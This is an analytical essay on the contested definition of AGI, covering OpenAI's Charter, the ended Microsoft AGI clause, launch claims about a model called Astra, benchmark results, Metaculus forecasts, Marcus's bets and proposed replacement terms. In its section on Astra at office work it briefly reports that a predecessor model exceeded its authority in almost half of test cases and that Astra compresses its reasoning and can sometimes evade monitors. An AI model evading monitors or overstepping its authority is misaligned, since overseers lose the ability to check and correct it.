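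Wages also change when machines take over a job. If a system drafts contracts for pennies, contract drafting soon makes up very little of what employers pay for, and the work that stays valuable is whatever the system can't do. A system might therefore outperform people at most of the work that was valuable in 2018 but never at most of the work that is currently valuable. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raises the related objection that the definition includes a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all.

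OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which avoids this problem but is even vaguer. Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. People sometimes confuse the two definitions, and at least one report on Astra attributes the second to the Charter.

One promise in the Charter depends on a usable threshold for AGI. OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". People who define AGI differently could disagree about whether that condition held.

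### The clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had a more urgent, financial reason to define AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their arrangement through OpenAI's announcements. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

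The Charter's definition was a poor basis for that decision. OpenAI would gain from saying its latest model qualified, Microsoft would gain from saying it didn't, and each could have chosen a meaning of "most" to suit itself.

In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more measurable definition of AGI in 2023. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. The companies hadn't disclosed the agreement, so this is the only step in the history that doesn't rest on their public statements.

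Profit is a strange measure of generality, because a company could make $100 billion from a program that only chose advertisements and nothing from a brilliant general assistant that it gave away. Tech Trenches calls the $100 billion figure "a payout threshold rather than a capability one", which seems right. Accountants can measure profit, but judging a system's *ability* to generate it still takes a forecast.

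On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a different procedure, in which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Courts do something similar when a jury decides, without a formula, whether a particular driver was "reckless". A panel can settle a dispute even when experts outside it still disagree. Microsoft's announcement didn't include the panel members' names or the definition they would use. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process remained the same.

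Two months later they changed the terms. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of amendments on 27 April:

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers | Until AGI | Ended |
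| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |

(The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%, before and after the change.)

The companies wrote that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but neither explicitly announced that the AGI clause had ended. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the wording to mean that it had. The list leaves the research rights unclear, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the term no longer had a contractual trigger.

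The companies tried using a profit figure and then a panel to determine whether AGI had been reached, and finally replaced AGI with dates and a sum of money. The end of 2030, unlike the arrival of AGI, is unambiguous. Two companies with excellent lawyers and a strong financial reason to find a workable boundary ended up doing without one. This doesn't prove that AGI is meaningless, since plenty of useful words would make bad contract terms.

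### What Altman, Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AGI "a very sloppy term" in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. In a 2026 Forbes profile, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, as techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts.

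Just before OpenAI released Astra, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. He was speaking on the Sources podcast, in the 1 September 2026 episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*.

Two days later, Brockman used the term to market Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces The New Stack's account of the press briefing. Brockman acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the contractual trigger no longer existed and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

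Information Age reported that Brockman also said at the briefing that he expected people looking back in a couple of years to date AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he had agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

Most headlines quoted Brockman's welcome but omitted his hedges. He said that a feeling was not unreasonable and that a future judgement might favour Astra, and both statements would be very hard to disprove. OpenAI made no such claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard notes, and listed benchmark results instead.

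Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", without defining AGI, and congratulated OpenAI on training Astra with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2026), he had deleted an earlier version of the post that put the number at 300,000.

He had already announced AGI once that year, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that it had been achieved. According to R&D World, his definition required only that an AI agent create a billion-dollar app, even one that was briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot reports that he had also called the milestone senseless on an earnings call that summer.

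OpenAI's leaders have since made large claims in different terms. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for those thresholds.

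Perplexity expresses the training loss as 2 raised to the average loss per token in bits. A model with an average loss of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity gives regulators a number to compare if everyone measures it on the same text in the same way, but models with similar average losses can still differ greatly in ability.

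The following day, Altman made a claim that went further than "the AGI era" and was no easier to check. He told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

### Marcus's rebuttal and the interests on each side

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and that this was an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Expansión summarises the longer case on his blog:

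1. Declaring that AGI has arrived without first defining it muddies the debate.
2. Astra has made important advances in some areas, such as programming, but still falls short of the conventional definitions.
3. Good benchmark results don't by themselves show that a system can cope generally, as a person can.

The first point is plainly right about Huang's September post. The second also needs a definition of AGI, and whether it is right depends on which one Marcus picks. Agüera y Arcas still thinks AGI arrived with the early language models, and Musser agrees that it would have arrived several years ago under some older definitions. Marcus's claim is much stronger under definitions that require an adult's full range of abilities.

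Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but his objection applies only to the claim that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities. A system could fail at a child's puzzle and still meet the Charter's definition, which concerns economically valuable work.

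Forrester, a research and advisory firm, disagreed with Marcus. Unlike Huang, it had published its own criteria, in August 2025, and it judged that Astra now met the first of four stages, "competent AGI". A system at this stage works effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. That is a weak standard for general AI, because a system that needs close supervision isn't highly autonomous, and one that works in a single domain sounds rather like the old description of narrow AI.

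Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and Huang plainly did. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and expects to sell many more chips. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and was raising about $3 billion at the time. The head of Crusoe had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI".

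OpenAI's incentives had changed with the contract. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and the payments to Microsoft would have ended if the panel had confirmed it. By September, the company could talk about an AGI era without triggering that review. Siegler thinks AGI had become a marketing term and OpenAI was using it that way. Critics had raised the same suspicion in March, saying that an ill-defined milestone lets companies build hype by claiming progress towards it (Fortune, 2026).

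The sceptics have interests as well. Marcus is best known for criticising claims like these, and has a bet that lists ten requirements for AGI. Forrester's article ends by inviting clients to book a session about what to do next. People on both sides can be sincere and still have something to gain. Their interests are a good reason to seek independent evidence, but they are not evidence about whether Astra can do the work.

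### Astra at office work

OpenAI's own figures show progress on work that takes many steps. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a workflow across several applications.

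Astra failed more often than it succeeded on AutomationBench, so it is hard to call it "highly autonomous", at least for that kind of work. Even at the best of these scores, a supervisor would have a lot to do. If Astra had a 72.6% chance of completing each of five independent tasks like those in OSWorld, it would complete all five only about 20% of the time. An employer who couldn't tell in advance which tasks would fail would have to check them all.

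These tests may be harder than ordinary office work, though, and people make mistakes too. Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle the Charter's second condition, which is about outperforming people. A score of 59% would be impressive if experienced office workers averaged 40% on the same tasks, but poor if they averaged 95%.

Independent rankings gave Astra a cooler reception than OpenAI's did. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models:

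- On its general index, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.
- On GDPval-AA v2, which uses workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below Sol.
- Astra also did worse than Sol on customer service, scientific programming in Python, and reasoning across long documents.
- In software engineering, it used about a third as many tokens as Sol.
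- On the general tests, it cost about 75% more per task, because OpenAI had raised the price per token to two and a half times Sol's.

The GDPval result matters most because GDPval is the closest of these tests to the Charter's "economically valuable work". A model that had just crossed the threshold for most such work would be unlikely to score below its predecessor. The general index is weaker evidence of a standstill, because it combines many tests and gains on some can cancel out losses on others. Both results fit a model that improved greatly at some things, including unfamiliar games, and got worse at others.

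OpenAI also briefly changed Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back, according to Live Science. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, blamed such shifts on "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small changes to find the highest score. Artificial Analysis confirmed that Astra hallucinates less than Sol, but on its own test Astra's rate was 51%, far above OpenAI's 4.2%, compared with 92% for Sol. The two tests measure different things, and an employer would need to know which one resembles her work.

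Autonomy also depends on whether people can safely leave a system alone. OpenAI reports that Astra stayed within the scope of its tasks in every security evaluation, whereas Sol exceeded its authority in almost half of the test cases. But according to Business Standard, OpenAI also says that Astra is harder to monitor because it has learned to compress its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests. A bank might reasonably refuse to let such a system make payments unsupervised, even if it nearly always got them right.

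The wider economy offers another kind of evidence. If a machine outperformed people at most paid work, firms would have a strong reason to use it, and the effects should eventually appear in output and employment. In Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, Altman says he expected this much sooner and had thought GPT-4 would quickly disrupt the software business. He blames the delay on habit, saying "the economy just has so much inertia". The article's writer instead blames the tools, which he says lose too much nuance and accuracy to be useful in his own job.

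Slow adoption fits both explanations. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, even though the motors worked well. New companies are a better test, because they have no old software, staff or habits to protect. If Astra could do most office work better and more cheaply than people, a firm with a handful of employees should be able to undercut established accountants, insurers and law firms. Altman told the Amazon conference that startups already do in a weekend what would once have felt like years of work. That would be good evidence if it held across many industries and customers kept paying for the results.

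On the evidence so far, Astra doesn't meet the Charter's definition. It can work alone for longer than earlier models, but it still fails too often on multi-step workflows. Nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most kinds of paid work, even excluding physical work, and Brockman didn't claim that it does.

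## Whether the goalposts were moved

OpenAI published the Charter's definition in 2018, so it can't have chosen the wording to suit or exclude Astra. Few other standards in this dispute are as old or as fixed. People who think AGI has arrived say that sceptics raise the standard whenever a model meets it, while sceptics say that enthusiasts have lowered the standard until a model could meet it.

### What would count as moving them

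Moving the goalposts is something a particular person does over time, so showing it takes dated statements. A sceptic has done it if:

1. she said that a machine able to do some task would be generally intelligent;
2. a machine then did the task;
3. she now denies that this was her standard.

An enthusiast moves the goalposts in the opposite direction when he sets a standard for AGI, sees machines fall short of it, and then announces AGI under an easier standard without admitting the change.

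A critic who said in 2020 that a system that can't do arithmetic isn't an AGI named one requirement for AGI, so she doesn't move the goalposts by asking for more once models can do arithmetic. A failed prediction doesn't show that the goalposts moved either. A critic who said that language models would never write working programs was wrong about language models, but she may have said nothing about what AGI is.

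People who say the goalposts were moved also tend to treat the critics as one person. If one critic asked for good conversation in 2010 and another asks for reliable office work in 2026, the standard seems to have risen, although neither critic changed theirs.

People can have good reasons to give up a test, too. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The jug wouldn't fit in the cupboard because it was too wide." Changing "wide" to "narrow" changes the answer from the jug to the cupboard. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* explains that the challenge was meant to rule out success through statistics drawn from large collections of text, but such statistics worked far better than anyone had anticipated. Someone who lost faith in the challenge for that reason had learned something about it. Steven Novella, in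 *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), compares this with medicine, where experts revise the definitions of diagnoses as they learn more. A critic should be able to explain what is wrong with the test without mentioning that a machine passed it.

Finally, a person may insist on the exact wording of a criterion that others remember loosely. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and their published rules give each judge two hours with each candidate. Kapor wouldn't be moving the goalposts if he refused to concede over GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations.

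### The AI effect and chess

The complaint that the goalposts keep moving is much older than chatbots. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics said it wasn't thinking. People now call this the AI effect. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* attributes a shorter version to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: AI is always what the computer can't do yet.

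Tesler said that people had misquoted him, and that he had been talking about "intelligence", not "artificial intelligence". People don't contradict themselves if they stop calling a route planner AI once everyone has one, just as they stopped calling cars horseless carriages. Saying that route planning never took intelligence is a stronger claim, and anyone who had earlier said that it did would need to explain the change. But McCorduck's chorus is made up of many people, and some of them can object to each new success even if every member keeps to one standard throughout.

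In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and could do more than play chess. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

Hofstadter's case roughly fits the first two steps but not the third, because he openly admitted he had been wrong. He also had a good reason to change his mind, since Deep Blue could only play chess, yet his 1979 view would have required him to call it generally intelligent.

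### What people asked for before 2022

Chen and colleagues argued in Nature that current models are AGI. They object to hypotheses that are "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements", which they call dogmatic. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that the understanding of AGI stayed broadly stable for many years, until some people began "weakening the term". They describe several ways of doing this, including defining AGI by broad performance on benchmarks or by economically useful work.

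Texts from before 2022 make both stories look too simple. The last column below is a judgement about the leading models of 2026:

| Author and date | What the text asks for | Met in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Replacing a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation | No |
| Voss, 2002 | Learning new knowledge and skills from experience | Partly, with a harness that keeps notes |
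| Pennachin and Goertzel, 2006 | Autonomous self-control, with the program's own thoughts, worries and feelings | No, as far as anyone can tell |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Nothing in particular, because the measure is a scale without a threshold | Doesn't apply |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Nobody has shown it |
| Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020 | Reasoning across a wide range of domains | Very plausibly |

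Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that most of these standards are more demanding than the one in the Nature essay by Chen and colleagues. Pennachin and Goertzel required autonomy, for example, which the essay doesn't. But the table doesn't show a stable standard that somebody later weakened. Fitzgerald and colleagues had a very undemanding definition two years before ChatGPT. Defining AGI by work isn't new either, because Gubrud did something close to it in the first known use of the phrase.

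Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard, which is an odd choice. Legg and Hutter proposed a scale and set no threshold on it that could later be lowered. They also judge an agent entirely by the rewards it earns, regardless of how it works inside, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to treating behaviour as decisive.

The older texts also count against the accusation by Chen and colleagues. Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980, and Block published his look-up table argument a year later. A philosopher who rejects the Turing test on those grounds today is repeating an objection made decades before any language model could hold a conversation. Someone who says that a system must keep learning can cite Voss. These sceptics may be wrong, but they haven't retreated to new criteria.

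Turing's 1950 paper is also weak evidence that critics have moved the goalposts. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that the paper uses the word "intelligence" only once after its title. Turing asked whether machines can think, and Easwaran doubts that Turing would have assumed, as Chen and colleagues suggest, that people have *general* intelligence.

François Chollet probably didn't move the goalposts, though the charge looks more plausible in his case. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did so well on his ARC puzzles that some people asked whether it was AGI, and he replied with what Fortune (2024) called "an unequivocal no". Harder versions of the test followed in 2025 and 2026. This would count as moving the goalposts if he had earlier said that solving the first set would be enough for AGI. He is unlikely to have said so, because his 2019 paper treats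 general intelligence as a matter of degree. His foundation also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it was being consistent when it said the same about Astra. Anyone who wants to keep measuring progress has to replace a test that the best systems have nearly completed. Still, putting "AGI" in the name of a test encourages people to think that passing it means AGI.

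### The Metaculus question

One way to avoid the argument is to write the criteria down beforehand. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, did this in January 2020 with *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* The question defines an AGI as a single system that can:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for typed conversation;
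- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as a larger set called Winogrande;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

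The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game, so a developer can't just combine four specialised programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author, who signs himself Anthony, and two AI experts he chooses take a vote.

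By March 2023 the title had changed to *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known*, though the four tests were the same. A system that passed them would now be called "weakly general AI", a lesser title than in 2020. Although this looks suspicious, no system had passed all four tests when the name changed, so the second step is missing. The new name is probably more accurate, since the tests were already described on the original page as an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question on the site.

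In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that models had passed three of the four tests, leaving only the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT.

Each of those is open to question. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande and GPT-4 87.5%, both below the required 90%, although later models have probably passed it. GPT-4 did well enough on SAT mathematics, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how many SAT exams it had read. (Some quotations of the criteria omit that limit, so Metaculus may have relaxed it.)

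The Turing test is the most doubtful of the four. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to catch the machine out. Metaculus administrators have said that they expect reasonably well-informed judges, whereas GPT-4.5's judges were students and paid online participants. The prize itself doesn't settle the matter, since Metaculus' separate question about it, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous".

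Even if Mollick is right about all three, he names three different models, and the question requires a single one. This is the main reason the question was still open in 2026. A current model that can work out the ARC games might well manage Montezuma's Revenge, but somebody has to test it under the stated conditions. Some forecasters doubted early on that anyone would bother to combine these tasks, which have little commercial value together. The outcome therefore depends on what developers choose to demonstrate as well as what their systems can do.

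The forecasters' median date has moved a great deal:

| Date of the forecast | Median date for passing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Metaculus |

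The median fell less steadily than these rows suggest, since it had also stood at 2032 for part of 2020. Its long fall from 2042 began in the spring of 2022, about a year before GPT-4, when it dropped to 2036 after several new research papers. One forecaster then moved from 2034 to 2026 in response to Gato, a single DeepMind network that could both hold a conversation and play Atari games. By March 2023 the median was a little over two years away, and Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, asked whether this might be the fire alarm for AGI. January 2026 passed without a resolution, so the forecasters of 2023 were too early, at least about a public demonstration.

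The lower quartile of the latest forecast is 23 September 2026, about a month before the date of the copy. The rules allow this because the question resolves to the day on which someone first publicly described a successful system, even if the judges decide later. Some forecasters may think that a system already qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

### Marcus's lists and bets

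Gary Marcus is the sceptic whom people accuse most often, and he has made the accusation unusually easy to check. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, he offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks:

- follow a film;
- answer questions about a novel;
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description;
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

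Marcus would have lost if AI could do three of these by the end of 2029. Musk didn't take the bet.

Someone else did take a later one. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They left out the kitchen, along with anything else that required physical action, and sorted the rest by difficulty:

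| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs |

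Only six tasks fall in the first two groups, so Brundage needs at least two from the last. Even if he gets the proofs, he needs a prizewinning book, screenplay or discovery. This is much harder than the three out of five required in 2022, but the added difficulty alone doesn't show that the goalposts were moved. No system had met the earlier list when Marcus and Brundage published the new one, three years before the deadline, and Brundage accepted it. The harder tasks also came from an essay by Marcus about matching *leading* humans, which is a different claim from AGI.

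Brundage would owe $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he lost, while Marcus would owe only $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. On paper, those odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83% chance that Marcus would win. The same page showed a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's earlier, easier tasks before 2030, so forecasters apparently expected him to be wrong about those tasks but right about the harder ones in the bet.

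Marcus and Brundage have openly changed the terms since the signing. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proofs, they added a note that limits the test to papers whose background results are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or within easy reach of them. The limit makes the task easier than converting "arbitrary" proofs, but an AI would have to convert 20 out of 20. They also specified that the obituaries should match those in the New York Times in length and quality.

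Both men agree that success at eight tasks would be "strong evidence" that the "general" in AGI had been achieved. They don't say that failure would be strong evidence against it, and it couldn't be, because people are generally intelligent and almost nobody could do eight of the tasks. If AI manages only seven and Marcus wins, he can't fairly cite the result as proof that the machines lack general intelligence.

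The bet is still unresolved. *2025 in AI predictions* records a shorter-term forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Since then, leading models have learned the ARC games quickly. This is relevant to the video-game task, though the ARC games are far simpler than most commercial games. OpenAI's manuscripts with machine-checkable proofs are relevant to the mathematics task, but writing such a proof is different from converting proofs that other people have written. The judges have broad discretion over cases like these.

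The charge against Marcus fails so far, because he asked for reliability before ChatGPT and still does. But he has been inconsistent about autonomy. In October 2025 he put his name to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which lists ten abilities and doesn't include autonomy. A few months later, he and his co-authors faulted current models partly for lacking persistent goals. No system had come near full marks on the ten abilities, so he wasn't abandoning a standard that a machine had met. If a future model gets full marks and he rejects it for having no goals of its own, his accusers will have a real case.

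### Kazemi's definition

On 6 December 2024, soon after OpenAI released the full version of o1, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote on X that the company had already achieved AGI. He conceded that it hadn't built something "better than any human at any task", but said it had something "better than most humans at most tasks". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They’ve “Already Achieved AGI”*, called this a "convenient and unconventional definition" of AGI.

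The standard is easier to meet than it sounds. If people were divided equally among 100 trades, each trained in only one, a system with a few weeks' worth of skill in every trade would beat 99% of people at each trade, because most people have never tried to wire a house or read an X-ray. But it would lose to everyone at their own job. Morris and colleagues had avoided this problem a year earlier by comparing systems only with people who have the relevant skill.

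Kazemi also made his definition look moderate by contrasting it with an extreme one. Being better than any human at any task is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and hardly any older definitions required it. Most of the standards people had proposed, including his employer's, lie between the two definitions.

Novella replied that such claims depend on the definition of AGI. He found Kazemi's claim "somewhat reasonable" if AGI means being better than most humans at most tasks, but he didn't accept that definition, and he thought language models were still brittle. This seems the right way to treat the post. Kazemi put the definition and the claim that a system met it in the same few sentences, with no list of tasks and no results. He chose a definition that fits the system, which isn't quite the same as moving the goalposts. That would require evidence that he had held a stricter standard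 before.

### Which charges hold

OpenAI's leaders come closest to the enthusiast's way of moving the goalposts, which is to lower the standard for AGI. The company's Charter has defined AGI since 2018, and nobody has shown that Astra meets that definition, but Brockman still welcomed people to "the AGI era". His hedges let him deny having declared that AGI had arrived. Even so, by using a looser definition at a product launch, OpenAI benefits from a lower standard without having to defend it.

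A milder criticism of Chen and colleagues is that they could have said more plainly that their standard is lower than most of the older ones, especially on autonomy and continued learning. Nothing shows that any of the four used to hold a higher standard, and the same is true of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in 2023. Legg agreed that the pair had lowered the bar, but he meant a bar that other people had set.

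The general charge against sceptics can't be decided as it stands. Given how many people have commented on AI since the 1950s, some must have held the kind of hypothesis Chen and colleagues describe and then retreated from it. To prove the charge against anyone in particular, an accuser would need to show that the person once said some achievement would be sufficient. Such statements are rare because critics mostly say what machines can't do, and seldom what would satisfy them. This makes the charge hard to prove, but it also makes the critics hard to learn from, since a sceptic who never names a sufficient condition can't lose the argument whatever machines do.

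## Terms proposed in place of AGI

People tired of arguing over what counts as AGI can drop the term, as Altman has suggested, and use another. A replacement is only worth having if it settles cases that "AGI" leaves open. Two fair test cases are ChatGPT running GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, in a harness that lets it operate a computer.

| Term | In use since | Sorts AI by | ChatGPT, 2023 | Astra, 2026 |
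|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 2016 | Effect on society | Probably not | Too early to tell |
| Artificial capable intelligence | 2023 | Money it can make | No | Depends on a trial |
| Powerful AI | 2024 | A list of abilities | No | Not fully |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | 2026 | Ability to learn | No | No |
| Artificial jagged intelligence | About 2024 | Unevenness | Yes | Yes |
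| Foundation model | 2021 | How developers make and use it | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier model | 2023 | Rank among current models | Yes, but not by 2026 | Yes |
| General-purpose AI (EU law) | 2022 | Range of tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence | 1990s or earlier | Level | No | No |

The terms "transformative AI," "foundation model," "general-purpose AI" and "superintelligence" date from before ChatGPT or from around the time of its release. The others came later, although "powerful AI" is only an ordinary phrase that has been given a definition.

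### Terms for what AI does to the world

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to help the grant-maker Open Philanthropy decide how much AI mattered. He wanted to set aside questions such as whether a machine could have human-like consciousness, and to include systems that lack many human abilities, such as one that only analyses surveillance data but does it well enough to change how states control people. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly says the term is appealing because words such as AGI imply that people should worry mostly about human-like or very general systems.

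So an AI could be both narrow and transformative, which means that the term doesn't really replace "general". It asks a different question.

Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
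- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as autonomous weapons might be.

The second description is better drafted than the definition in OpenAI's Charter. It counts both jobs and wages, and it fixes the year so that the threshold doesn't change when machines make some work cheap. The first and third can only be confirmed in hindsight, so they can't be used to classify a new product. ChatGPT couldn't do most of the world's jobs in 2023, but historians might still decide that it started the transition.

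"Transformative AI" has also begun to acquire rival definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term to AGI but measures it with an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes for a particular job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. AI could reach that threshold before anything like an industrial revolution had begun, and Mann's definition is much closer to the Charter's idea of AGI than to Karnofsky's idea of a historic transition.

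Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed "artificial capable intelligence" in MIT Technology Review in July 2023. He thought what an AI could get done mattered more than whether it was intelligent, and suggested testing whether a system could use $100,000 to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to find a product, negotiate with manufacturers, arrange delivery and run the advertising, with people giving only minor approvals.

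In 2023, ChatGPT could have written the advertisements but not run the business. Astra would clearly pass or fail the test, but one success would be weak evidence of its ability. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding through luck, about ten in a thousand would succeed that way. A failure would also be weak evidence that it lacked ability, because most people would fail to turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months.

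### Terms for what AI is able to do

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he disliked the term AGI because it was imprecise and had collected too much hype and science fiction. His "powerful AI" has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
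- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and the internet.
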